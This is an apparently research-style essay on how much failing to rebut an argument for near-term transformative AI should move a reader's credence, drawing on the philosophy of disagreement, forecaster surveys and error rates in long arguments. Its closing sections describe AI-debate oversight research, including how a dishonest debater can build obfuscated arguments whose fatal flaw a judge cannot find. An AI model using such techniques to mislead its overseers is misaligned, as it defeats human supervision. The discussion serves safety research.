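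He uses "expertise" to mean familiarity with the whole type of evidence in question, which is more than understanding the argument. His example is a case for giving someone an honorary degree. The argument may list several admirable things the person has done, and a reader can check all of them, but only someone who knows the rest of the person's life can tell what it leaves out. The four-step argument for imminent transformative AI raises the same difficulty, because a careful reader can follow METR's trend without knowing which tasks or benchmarks would have shown a different trend.

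Fantl thinks that an amateur who can't fault an argument should set its details aside and count only the weak evidence that it looked good to her. One might object that her evidence also includes the argument's premises. Fantl answers with a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns that he has taken a drug that ruins most people's ability to solve such puzzles. He should become much less confident in his answer, even if he happens to be immune and his reasoning was perfect. Fantl thinks that a lack of expertise can have the same effect as the drug.

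If an amateur may set aside an argument she can't answer, it is unclear why she shouldn't set aside her own reasons too. Fantl considers several answers. One is that perception outweighs theory, but at a magic show theory outweighs perception, since nobody believes that the rabbit came from nowhere. Another is that people can dismiss an argument because similar ones have failed before. Fantl would like some version of this to work, but he worries that it would also discredit modern science, since many past scientific theories turned out to be false. The same worry applies to dismissing arguments for imminent transformative AI because AI has always been twenty years away. Fantl settles on familiarity. The amateur may keep her belief if it rests on evidence she is competent to judge and the argument against it relies on evidence she isn't competent to judge.

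Fantl limits this further when he discusses a difficult case. A surgeon tells a worker that he has a broken bone in his wrist. Later the worker sees his X-ray on a company doctor's desk, with a note saying that no fracture is visible. He can't read X-rays, but he should clearly become less sure that his wrist is broken. Fantl agrees, because such an X-ray would be surprising if the bone were broken. He thinks controversial subjects are different, since nobody should be surprised that there is an opposing argument that convinces many people.

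Readers need to separate the facts in an argument about AI from how skilfully they are presented. Another well-written case for short timelines is no surprise, but a measurement can be surprising. For example, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic should have surprised anyone who expected AI to be useless for research, even if they couldn't judge METR's methods. Amateurs have reason to discount their own verdict on an argument, but they should still take surprising results into account.

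### Ballantyne's objections

In 2024 the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne criticised the book in a symposium, and Fantl replied. Ballantyne agrees that people can sometimes dismiss an argument without finding the flaw. Someone might read an article by tobacco-funded scientists, see nothing wrong with it, and still know that smoking causes cancer. But Ballantyne thinks this works because the reader knows about the scientific consensus and who paid for the article, and that being an amateur has little to do with it.

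His main complaint concerns an amateur who knows that if she had become an expert and still found no flaw in the argument, she would have to change her mind. It seems odd that she can keep her confident view only because she never did the work. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, suggests that she could instead reason that the argument would look worrying to her in any case, because she doesn't really understand it. She still knows that the conclusion is false, so she can presume that an expert would find the mistake.

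This reply works only if she still knows. It also depends on her not having heard how experts responded to the argument. Fantl concedes that she may lose her knowledge if she learns that an expert couldn't find a flaw either. That is a large concession for a public debate like the one about AI, because anyone who follows it soon learns how some well-informed people have reacted to the main arguments.

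Ballantyne also distrusts "felt obviousness", the sense that something just couldn't be true. Fantl counts it as a possible source of knowledge, but Ballantyne says an amateur's sense of what is obvious hasn't developed through contact with a representative sample of the evidence. Fantl answers that people need no training in moral philosophy to know that some acts are horribly wrong, and that laypeople also have other kinds of support. They know, for instance, that the Earth goes round the Sun.

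Both replies seem right about those examples, but neither helps much with AI timelines. Fantl suggests that a feeling of obviousness may draw on a lifetime of experience. If psychic powers were common, that experience would probably include some sign of them. But most of a person's past would look much the same whether transformative AI was going to arrive in 2032 or in 2100, so the feeling that it couldn't possibly come soon is weak evidence. Changes on the scale of the industrial revolution have been very rare, which is a reason for a low prior, but a low prior isn't enough for someone to know that transformative AI won't come soon.

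Ballantyne also asked whether the book could guide anyone, since people often think they know things they don't. Fantl says it isn't a complete guide. "If the dish contains no peanuts, you can serve it to someone with a peanut allergy" is true and important, even though a cook who is wrong about the peanuts may kill somebody by following it. Similarly, it can be true that people who know they are right should disregard opposing arguments, even though people who only think they know will misuse the rule.

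### A reader with a 10% credence

Fantl's conclusion is about people who know that they are right, so it doesn't apply to someone with a 10% credence in imminent transformative AI, who doesn't know that it isn't coming. Fantl more or less says this. Among the arguments he would expect to be unable to fault, he lists some whose conclusions he is confident are false, though he feels he doesn't quite know it. He also allows that someone who rightly worries that an argument may be sound should arguably be willing to become less confident in response.

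His point about surprise does carry over, because it depends on likelihood ratios and not on knowledge. If the amateur and the expert from before both start at 10% instead of 1%, then after failing to find a flaw, the amateur should rise to about 11.5% and the expert to about 68%. Only the amateur has good reason to hold nearly firm.

It is unclear whether anybody could know that transformative AI is more than ten years away. Tsvi's figure of 1% or lower for around 2030 comes close to a claim of knowledge about that date, but his theory about the ideas a strong mind needs is at least as hard to test as the arguments on the other side. Fantl's protection is for people who understand the grounds of their own belief much better than the opposing argument, and hardly anyone seems to be in that position about the future of AI. Tsvi knows the subject well, so he presumably understands the opposing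 arguments too. A layperson who finds the forecasts hard to judge will usually find the sceptical essays just as hard.

Applied to this question, Fantl's dogmatism supports a small increase in credence for most readers. It supports no increase only for readers who are equally likely to be stumped by the argument whether or not its conclusion is true.

### Selection effects

Alexander and Fantl are concerned with how well a reader can judge the arguments she meets. She can also be misled by a **selection effect**, a distortion that arises when those arguments are not a fair sample of the ones that could be made. In his 2023 essay, Sempere suggests that this has happened with AI risk, because a small and clever community has spent a great deal of time producing convincing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into looking for counterarguments.

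He quotes a discussion in his forecasting group, Samotsvety, in which one member compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so the defenders have an answer to every common objection, and a fair-minded newcomer will think their case stronger than it is. Something similar may happen with AI risk, because people who find it absurd when they first hear about it move on, while those who find it plausible stay and improve the case for it. If the people who left had to spend years developing their objections, the sceptical case might be much stronger than it is now.

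Sempere adds that newcomers tend to face this community one at a time. He paraphrases some advocates as saying that every newcomer rejects their view for a different reason, and that they can convince each one, but only by discussing that person's own objections. This would produce a steady stream of converts even if all the objections together outweighed the advocates' case. When a newcomer fails to win the exchange, then, it is mostly because the advocates were better prepared.

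Failing to rebut an argument can be much weaker evidence for its conclusion when the argument was selected from many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious attempt to argue for a claim has a 10% chance of producing something a particular reader can't answer if the claim is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. If one person makes one attempt and the reader can't answer it, the likelihood ratio is 2. If fifty people make independent attempts and she sees only the best, she will meet an argument she can't answer 99.5% of the time if the claim is true and 92% of the time if it is false. The ratio then falls to about 1.08, even though the argument she sees may be exactly the same.

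One commenter on the essay thought that people had perhaps put more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, but that this effort was shallower, of the kind that goes into winning an office argument or writing a newspaper column. The commenter also thought that the AI risk community was much more inclined than Christian apologists to look for flaws in its own arguments, and that wider society pushed people away from believing in AI risk because the idea of AI overthrowing humanity sounds so strange.

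The commenter's best point was that the debate is old. Ten times as much effort on one side matters a lot when people are looking for the tenth argument, but much less when they are looking for the thousandth, because few important considerations are left to find. In the invented example, going from fifty attempts to five hundred makes almost no difference to what the reader meets, so if sceptics have already made fifty good attempts, it hardly matters that believers have made more.

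However, this doesn't make a failed rebuttal strong evidence. In an old debate where both sides have worked hard, the reader should expect to meet arguments she can't answer for both conclusions, whichever is true. A one-sided result would be informative. If sceptics have made fifty serious attempts to argue against the claim and she can answer them all, its odds should rise by a factor of about 15. If they have made only five, the factor is about 1.3. Sempere and his critic are really disagreeing about whether the number of attempts is closer to fifty or five, and neither of them counted.

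Another commenter, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at around 5%, said that worries like Sempere's were already part of why that figure was so low. Such a reader would be double counting those worries by also using them to dismiss a failed rebuttal.

One of the forecasters Sempere quotes points out that defenders of evolution built up the same kind of resources against creationists, so an imbalance of effort doesn't show that the better-resourced side is wrong. Sempere himself wonders whether he has made it impossible for other people's arguments to move him. He mentions some things that still could, including his own experiments with the newest models and a record of which ways of thinking had predicted AI progress best.

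### From catastrophe to timelines

The essay is about existential risk, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Sempere put that risk at around 10%. He separately gave a figure of about 40% for advanced, power-seeking AI being possible and affordable to build by 2070. Some of his reasons for skepticism, such as his doubts about whether modern AI systems will want to take over the world, concern only the danger and have no bearing on when transformative AI will arrive.

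His point about selection does carry over, since many of the people who worry about catastrophe also write about timelines, and people who expect little to change have little reason to write detailed scenarios. His complaint about reasoning "in the limit" carries over too, because an argument may show that AI would transform the world if it kept improving for long enough without showing that this will happen within ten years. His remarks about social pressure also apply to both subjects. He noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and took this as a sign that something other than evidence was influencing them.

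Selection is probably a smaller problem for timelines, though. Forecasts about the next few years can soon be checked against events, whereas an argument about human extinction can't be checked that way until it is too late. Much of the evidence for the four-step argument also consists of measurements made since Sempere wrote. People can still choose which benchmarks to cite, but they can't produce a favourable trend just by thinking for longer.

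Selection is a good reason to keep the update small. It would justify making no update at all only if the people making the case were certain to find an unanswerable argument whether or not they were right.

### The demand for direct evidence

Some critics think that theoretical arguments should count for very little, however good they look, until there is direct evidence. Many of them were responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write that a book with that title ought to be full of evidence for its claim, but isn't. Reason's reviewer, in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, says that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead.

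Those complaints are about catastrophe, but a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum has made a similar case against short timelines. The critic objects to arguments told as stories, such as *AI 2027*, because one can always tell another story with a different ending. The critic also objects to forecasting models built for the occasion, and compares them to the estimates politicians produce before the critic's city council decides on a new railway. Politicians in favour produce optimistic estimates of costs and passengers, those against produce pessimistic ones, and an ordinary citizen can't tell which assumptions are wrong. The critic advises laypeople to be very sceptical of any model without academic consensus behind it.

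One can put most of this in terms of likelihood ratios. If a skilled modeller could have reached any date by adjusting a few assumptions, the date is hardly evidence, and a reader who can't find the bad assumption has learned very little. "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is Bayes' rule applied to a low prior. A reader who starts at 1% needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds, and no amateur will get that from failing to find a flaw. A reader who starts at 10% needs a ratio of 9, which is still a lot.

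But a low ratio is still above 1, so the demand is unreasonable if it means that arguments count for nothing. Nobody can observe the 2030s yet, so every forecast about them, including the forecast that life will go on much as before, depends on some theory about which past trends will continue. Somebody who refuses to update on theory would have to reject that forecast of little change too.

The critic's more useful objection is that believers cite rapid progress on METR's benchmark as evidence about the rest of the economy, even though it may show rather little about it. METR's tasks cover a limited range of work, and many of them are unlike real programming. Programming is also a field in which computers can check many answers automatically, and companies can train their models on tasks that resemble a benchmark. Patel's examples from mathematics don't fully answer this objection, since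 mathematics also has checkable answers.

This objection barely disputes the first of the four steps and is mainly about what people infer from it. A reader who accepts the objection should treat the measurements as real evidence but give only a little weight to her failure to find fault with the inferences. She should still raise her credence slightly, and raise it further if AI starts to speed up work whose results no computer can check.

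## The case for deferring to other informed people

A novice who fails to find a flaw in an argument for imminent transformative AI has learned very little, so her credence hardly changes even if she updates. She may learn much more from what better-informed people believe after reading the same argument. She has reason to expect transformative AI within ten years if most of them do, and reason to doubt it if most of them don't, even if she could never say where the argument goes wrong.

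Philosophers usually begin with the easier case of disagreement between equals. An **epistemic peer** is someone about as well informed and as able to judge a question as oneself. **Conciliationism** is the view that learning a peer disagrees should move one's credence towards the peer's. On the **steadfast view**, one may sometimes keep one's credence despite the disagreement. Few readers of AI forecasts are the forecasters' peers, but if a reader should move towards a peer, she should presumably move further towards someone who knows more.

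### Splitting a restaurant bill

The best-known example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. One of them works out in his head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagree, each is right as often as the other. Neither is tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks each should give the two figures roughly equal credence. He compares them to two people whose watches, of the same make and age, show 4:10 and 4:20, where neither person should trust a watch more because it is his own.

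The friend who got $43 might reply that he has just done the sum and can see that $45 is wrong. But he knew before dinner that if they disagreed, he would find his own reasoning convincing. He would have said then that they were equally likely to be wrong, and finding his reasoning convincing now shouldn't change that.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own, which he calls the equal weight view. He imagines two friends who think they are equally good at judging horse races. They watch a long series of races and compare their judgments, but never learn the official results. If one of them trusts himself more and is 70% confident of being right each time they disagree, then after twenty disagreements he should be about 95% sure that he has been right more often than his friend. That is absurd, because nobody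 has checked either friend's judgments.

### Choosing peers without begging the question

Suppose the second friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen agrees that the first friend can more or less ignore this answer, but not on the grounds that he got $43 himself. He can ignore it because checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second friend probably didn't do that check. In general, Christensen requires people to judge who is more likely to have made a mistake without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. A parent who is sure that her child is the best violinist in the school does poorly on this test, since anyone can know, without hearing the child play, that parents overrate their children.

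This rules out a common way of dismissing AI forecasters, which is to reason that because transformative AI is decades away, a forecaster who expects it by 2030 must be a poor judge. A sceptic can still point to the forecaster's bad record on other questions, or to a financial interest.

Elga's version of the requirement also covers people who aren't equals. When a person learns of a disagreement, she should be as confident that she is right as she would have been beforehand about being right in a disagreement of that sort. "Beforehand" means setting aside her own reasoning about the question and what she knows of the other person's. If she would have been 80% confident of being right in a disagreement where her friend had to think in hot weather, and they then disagree on a hot day, she should be 80% confident that she is right.

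Elga argues that deferring in this way would not force people to give up almost every controversial opinion. He gives the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is clever and honest but wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion either. If Ann set aside her views on all the related questions as well as on abortion, Elga thinks there would be no definite fact about how reliable she considers Beth.

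Tsvi and Demski are in a similar position. They disagree about creativity in language models, about how much it would prove if a model learned from human-sized amounts of text, and about how many ideas a strong mind needs. Each could say that the other is wrong about too many related questions to count as a peer on timelines. Such reasoning makes it easy for people with opposing worldviews to keep ignoring one another, and in a 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk the two sides hardly converged. However, only people who already have views on the related questions can use Elga's reasoning to avoid deferring. A newcomer with no opinion about how much text a mind needs has no such grounds for ranking Demski below Tsvi, or either of them below herself.

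### Does the original evidence still count?

Thomas Kelly thinks the equal weight view ignores evidence. In one case from his *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, two peers study the same facts. One has a credence of 0.2 in a hypothesis, which is what the facts support. The other misjudges the facts and has a credence of 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one made a mistake.

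In another case, the facts support a credence of 0.3, but both peers misread them, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they split the difference, they both end up at 0.8. The equal weight view implies that 0.8 is now the reasonable credence, although neither has a good reason for it. It also implies that two people who have talked each other into short timelines on bad evidence could become reasonable in the same way.

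On Kelly's "total evidence view", both the original evidence and other people's reactions to it count, each according to its strength. Even someone who judged the original evidence correctly therefore shouldn't ignore a peer who disagrees, though Kelly was once much more sympathetic to the idea that she could. He imagines a mathematician who finds a genuine proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one by one. They all wrongly tell her it is unsound, and she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain of it. Christensen makes the same point with a diner who gets one answer while seventeen arithmetic whizzes all get another. A large number of independent opinions can outweigh almost any original evidence.

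Kelly seems right that evidence still matters after people have reacted to it. But his objection mostly helps people who have judged the argument correctly, and they can't directly check that they have. If Tsvi has found a flaw in the case for short timelines, he may be entitled to move less than halfway towards Demski. A reader who looked for a flaw and found none doesn't have that reason to move less. She may have other evidence against the conclusion, such as the rarity of changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, but the forecasters presumably know about that too.

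### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

Many able philosophers reject conciliationism. A conciliationist who regards them as peers should therefore become less confident of conciliationism, and if enough of them disagree, he should apparently give it up. It is odd that following a view could require someone to abandon it.

Christensen accepts the first part of this. In a footnote he says that if half of his philosophical peers read his paper carefully and remain unconvinced, and he has no independent reason to think the mistake is theirs, he should be less confident of its conclusions. This is consistent and doesn't show that conciliationism is false. People can also act sensibly on a principle they are unsure of. Suppose a reader with a credence of 10% meets a peer with a credence of 60%. She gives a 50% chance to conciliationism, on which she should move to 35%, and a 50% chance to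 a steadfast view, on which she should stay at 10%. Averaging the two gives 22.5%, so she still moves toward her peer, but half as far as she would if she were sure of conciliationism. A drawback of this reply is that how far she moves on AI depends partly on how many philosophers disagree about how to respond to disagreement.

### Combining 10% and 60%

The simplest way to give two credences equal weight is to take the plain average, which for 10% and 60% is 35%. Another method is to average the log odds:

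log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11, and a credence of 60% is odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. The square root of their product is about 0.41, which is a credence of 29%.

The methods can differ much more when one credence is close to 0 or 1. The plain average of Tsvi's 1% and Demski's initial 50% is 25.5%, but averaging their log odds gives about 9%. The second figure is lower because going from 50% to 1% takes very strong evidence, and averaging log odds assumes that Tsvi has such evidence.

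The better method depends on why the two people disagree. If the reader thinks that one of them has judged the evidence correctly, and that either is equally likely to be right, the law of total probability gives the plain average. Averaging log odds works better when new evidence arrives. Suppose both people later learn something with a likelihood ratio of 2. With log odds, the reader gets 45% whether she combines their credences before or after they update. With plain averages, she gets 52% if she combines first and 47% if they update first.

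Neither method is right when people have separate evidence. If two people started at 50% and each reached 60% from independent evidence, someone who trusts both should go to about 69%, higher than either. Elga also notes that the equal weight view doesn't in general amount to simple averaging, since the same friend may be a peer in arithmetic but not in ethics.

For most readers, the choice of method matters less than how much weight they give the other person:

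| Weight given to the person at 60% | Plain average | Average in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22.5% | 18% |
| 50% | 35% | 29% |
| 75% | 47.5% | 44% |
| 90% | 55% | 54% |

Unequal weights need a justification that doesn't depend on the disputed question. Good justifications include more evidence, more time spent on the problem, a better record on similar questions, and the absence of some known bias. Even a small advantage can matter. Christensen imagines two doctors who are each 65% confident of a different diagnosis for the same patient. If the first knows that his colleague's reasoning is slightly more reliable, he should treat the patient for the disease she suspects. Similarly, a reader who has spent a weekend on AI forecasts should usually give more than half the weight to an honest person who has spent five years on them. The reader should give that person less weight if, for example,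 they have been badly wrong about AI before.

### What a failed rebuttal adds

So far the reader knows only that someone informed has a credence of 60%, and she might suspect that it rests on a mistake. Kelly compares people who know only each other's credences to the owners of two thermometers that show different temperatures, neither of whom can see how the readings were produced. People who share their reasons can look "underneath the hood".

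Suppose the reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the forecaster's view rests on a serious mistake. If it does, she should stay at 10%. Otherwise, she should give him equal weight and move to 35%. Her credence before reading his argument should therefore be 20%. If she reads it and finds no flaw, the chance of a mistake falls. The novice described earlier, who catches 20% of bad arguments, should then move from 20% to 21%, and the expert, who catches 80%, should move to 29%.

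For the novice, nearly all of the change comes from learning what the forecaster believes, and her failure to rebut him adds about one point. For the expert, the two matter about equally. Failing to rebut someone's argument weakens one possible reason for ranking that person lower, but not by much unless the search for a rebuttal was a good one.

On a strict reading of Christensen's requirement, however, the reader could not use a flaw she thinks she has found as a reason for trusting the forecaster less, because her judgement that it is a flaw is part of the dispute. She would then lose no legitimate reason for distrust by failing to find one. An exception would be a blunder that a much more reliable check can expose, like the $450 share or an arithmetic error in a forecasting model. On Kelly's view, real flaws count whether or not the check is independent, so failing to find one matters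 more.

A failed rebuttal supports the argument, but it is also **higher-order evidence**, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. It suggests that the reader may be worse at judging such arguments than she thought. If she is deferring to others, that is a reason to give her own credence less weight and theirs more, though on the steadfast view it may be a reason to change nothing.

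Failing to rebut an argument for imminent transformative AI can lower the credence of someone who defers to other informed people. Suppose her credence is 50%, most informed people are at 20%, and she tries to rebut the argument to test her view. If she mainly learns from failing that she can't judge the question well, she should move towards 20%. Deferring doesn't automatically move her towards the view of the argument's author, who is only one of the people who have studied the question.

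### What informed people currently expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters selected for an outstanding record on short-range questions. It also surveys members of the public. The institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It had asked panelists for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which they would expect this if it happens. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

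1. It "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The standard is how people performed in 2025, and the system must beat it on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job.
2. Running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The survey also asked about overall impact, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts electricity at Level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at Level 9, and the rise of humans at Level 10.

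| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability that most panelists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | Not reported |
| Median year, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 | Not reported |
| Average probability of Level 9 or 10 impact by 2040 | 35% | 31.5% | Lower |
| Median year when AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

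The median expert also gave a 25% chance that agreement on AGI would come by 2039, assuming it comes before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The impact question gives a higher figure, perhaps because it reports averages, which a few very confident people can raise, and because AI might transform the world without meeting every part of the AGI definition. The panel might also take some time to agree that AGI exists after it arrives. If Level 9 is about where the industrial revolution belongs, a reader who adopted the panel's view would have a credence of perhaps 15% to 25% in transformative AI within ten years. Deferring to the panel should therefore raise a credence of 10% and greatly lower one of 60%.

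These answers date from April and May 2026, before METR's October assessment of research at Anthropic. When one trusts advisers' judgement but has information they lack, Elga's rule is to believe what they would believe if they had it. Among panel members who answered both times, the average expected impact had already risen over the previous nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. One might reasonably guess that METR's findings would raise the panel's forecasts a little further, though most individuals had changed theirs by less than one level.

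People who work at AI companies expect much more from AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. 91% of the staff, but only 39% of the adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but 5% of US workers, think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by then. These figures are shares of people, not credences, so if 91% of staff think something more likely than not, their average credence could still be 70%. A Nobel-level discovery would also fall well short of transforming the world.

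### Inside knowledge, money and self-selection

Anthropic's staff may be better informed than the panel. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Staff see the newest models, and some have presumably seen evidence that outsiders can't. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of US adults say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it. But Anthropic has reorganised its work around AI agents, and much of that work is programming, so its employees may overestimate how quickly AI will spread elsewhere.

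They also have money at stake. Anthropic's *Announcements* record that it began marketing its shares to investors on 10 November 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes it as a $1 trillion public company. Employees who own shares gain if investors expect rapid progress. This is a legitimate reason to give their forecasts less weight, because one can know about their financial interest without taking a view on timelines, but it isn't a reason to ignore them, since people with an interest in a claim can have good evidence for it.

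Self-selection may matter more than money. Many people join AI companies or research groups because an argument about AI convinced them. Suppose a thousand people read such an argument and it convinces fifty. Forty of those fifty go into the field, along with ten of the unconvinced. Then 80% of the people in the field accept the argument, even though it convinced only 5% of its readers. The right figure to use is probably somewhere in between, because the people who joined the field have thought about the argument for longer, while many of the others may have dismissed it in a few minutes.

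Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they earned the title by forecasting things other than AI. If self-selection explained most of what the panel's experts believe, one would expect superforecasters to give clearly later dates for AGI, but their median year is slightly earlier than the experts'. This suggests that the experts' forecasts don't just reflect who chose to work on AI, although skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones.

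### Counting one opinion many times

The agreement between experts and superforecasters would be stronger evidence if the two groups had reached their views separately, but superforecasters read the experts, and both groups read METR. Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and gives an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Almost all the philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between analytic truths, which are true by virtue of meaning, and synthetic ones. Most of those who trained at Harvard, where the leading philosopher rejected the distinction, rejected it too. The number of philosophers on each side would therefore mostly reflect how many students each department had taught.

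A reader's credence can depend heavily on whether other people reached their views independently. Suppose ten forecasters all expect transformative AI within ten years, and that one such opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they reached their views independently, a reader who starts at 10% should go to about 99%. If nine of them adopted the view of the first, she should go only to about 18%. The nine may be sensible to defer, since, as Kelly points out, a student who believes a better-informed teacher may be more reliable than one who works everything out alone. But their agreement adds no evidence beyond the first forecaster's opinion.

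Real forecasters fall between these extremes, and it is hard to tell where. Demski's timelines used to follow whoever he had last talked to. Anyone who averaged his forecast with Kokotajlo's just after the two had spoken would have counted Kokotajlo's view at least one and a half times. The same can happen on a larger scale when panelists look up other forecasters' views before answering.

This objection to counting heads leaves the case for deferring to informed people largely intact. But it implies that deference works only if enough people don't defer. If everyone who couldn't fault the four-step argument adopted the average view of the field, and everyone in the field did the same, a mistake in the original argument could survive indefinitely. One remedy is for forecasters to publish two credences, one based on their own reasoning alone and one that also takes other people's views into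 account. Readers could then combine the first figures without counting anyone twice, and use the second to see how far each forecaster trusts the others.

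## How often a flawed argument survives scrutiny

Whether a reader should update, hold firm or defer depends a lot on how often a bad argument gets past the people who check it. Long arguments are the hardest to check, because a mistake could be in more places and readers have less time to check each one.

### An argument with ten steps

Suppose an argument has ten necessary steps, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a fatal flaw. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of such arguments would fail.

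A reader now checks every step, catching 30% of fatal flaws and never seeing a flaw that isn't there. If she finds nothing, the chance that any one step is sound rises from 95% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.7), or 96.4%. The chance that all ten are sound is then about 70%, so she should still assign a 30% probability to the argument being flawed. If she caught 90% of flaws and found nothing, that probability would be 5%.

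| Share of flaws the reader catches | Chance of finding nothing if the argument is flawed | Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | Chance the argument is flawed after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 1.5 | 30% |
| 60% | 35% | 2.9 | 19% |
| 90% | 8% | 12 | 5% |

A single catch rate can be misleading, because people are good at finding some kinds of flaw and very bad at finding others. Suppose half of the fatal flaws are in the text, where the reader catches 90% of them, and half are in code that she never opens. She may correctly believe that she rarely misses a mistake in what she reads. But after finding nothing, she should still give a 25% chance that the argument is flawed. Even if she reread the text until she had ruled out every flaw in it, that chance would only fall to 23%.

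### Steps the conclusion doesn't need

One can reply that this calculation treats every detail of an argument as necessary to its conclusion, when many details are only illustrations. *AI 2027* describes events month by month, including China's theft of an AI model, but transformative AI could arrive within ten years without that theft. If the conclusion needs only four of the ten steps, the chance of a fatal flaw starts at 19% and falls to 13% after the weaker reader finds nothing.

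Several arguments may also support the same conclusion. If two independent ten-step arguments each have a 40% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 16%. If they share five steps, that chance rises to 27%. Many arguments for short timelines do share steps, since they extend METR's trend or assume that AI will speed up AI research.

This reply works well for a loose conclusion, such as "within ten years", but less well for "by the end of 2027", because a precise date usually depends on more of the details.

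### Flaws that nobody can locate

For some arguments, there may be no reader who catches 90% of flaws. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests of a proposal for supervising AI systems. Under the proposal, two AIs would argue about a question too hard for a human to answer, narrowing their dispute until a human could judge the small point that remained. In the tests, people played the debaters and argued about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The researchers call this the **obfuscated arguments problem**.

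Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller prime factors, but finding them is far beyond any known practical method. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. No prime factor is smaller than X.
2. No prime factor is larger than X.

At least one claim must be false, and both debaters know it. But an opponent who could reliably identify the false one, here and in every narrower range, could find the factors. A judge who checks a narrow range at random will almost certainly find that the dishonest debater's claim about it is true.

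The method for ordinary questions is similar. To defend an answer, the debater looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, either the debater is defending something true or the argument contains many plausible falsehoods, and even the debater doesn't know which claims are false.

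This can happen without dishonesty. Someone who sincerely believes in short timelines and picks the supporting claim that seems most likely at each stage is doing much the same thing. The RSA example also gives Fantl's dogmatist some support, because the honest debater knows the conclusion is false without being able to say where the argument goes wrong. But the debater has a proof, and nobody has a proof that transformative AI is far off.

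Barnes and Christiano couldn't find a reliable difference between obfuscated arguments and honest ones. Some of the honest arguments they wrote out about physics problems had around thirty claims with less than half of the argument expanded, and an error in any one of many claims could ruin the whole argument. A failed rebuttal is strong evidence for an argument only if a flaw would have been easy to find. An honest debater can sometimes persuade the judge that this is so, but mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

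Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument of this kind if it is short enough that a search would find even a single flaw, or so robust that it fails only if it has many flaws. Suppose a reader checks ten randomly chosen steps of a hundred-step argument. If a single flaw makes the argument fail, she has a 10% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when it has at least twenty flaws, she has about a 90% chance of finding one or more of them when it does fail.

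### Estimating instead of searching

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a debate in which the critic doesn't have to locate the flaw. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator says how likely each is to be true. The prover picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a human can judge. The prover scores points by predicting the direction of the estimator's mistakes.

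If a prover makes ten claims and neither side knows which one is false, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't reliably improve on these estimates, so she gains very little by hiding a flaw from everyone, including herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about the prover's expected score, where *d* is the number of rounds of breaking down claims and ρ measures how fragile the argument is:

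- An honest prover can get at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, on nearly all questions.
- For any prover, some estimator can hold her average score to at most (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η is a small error.

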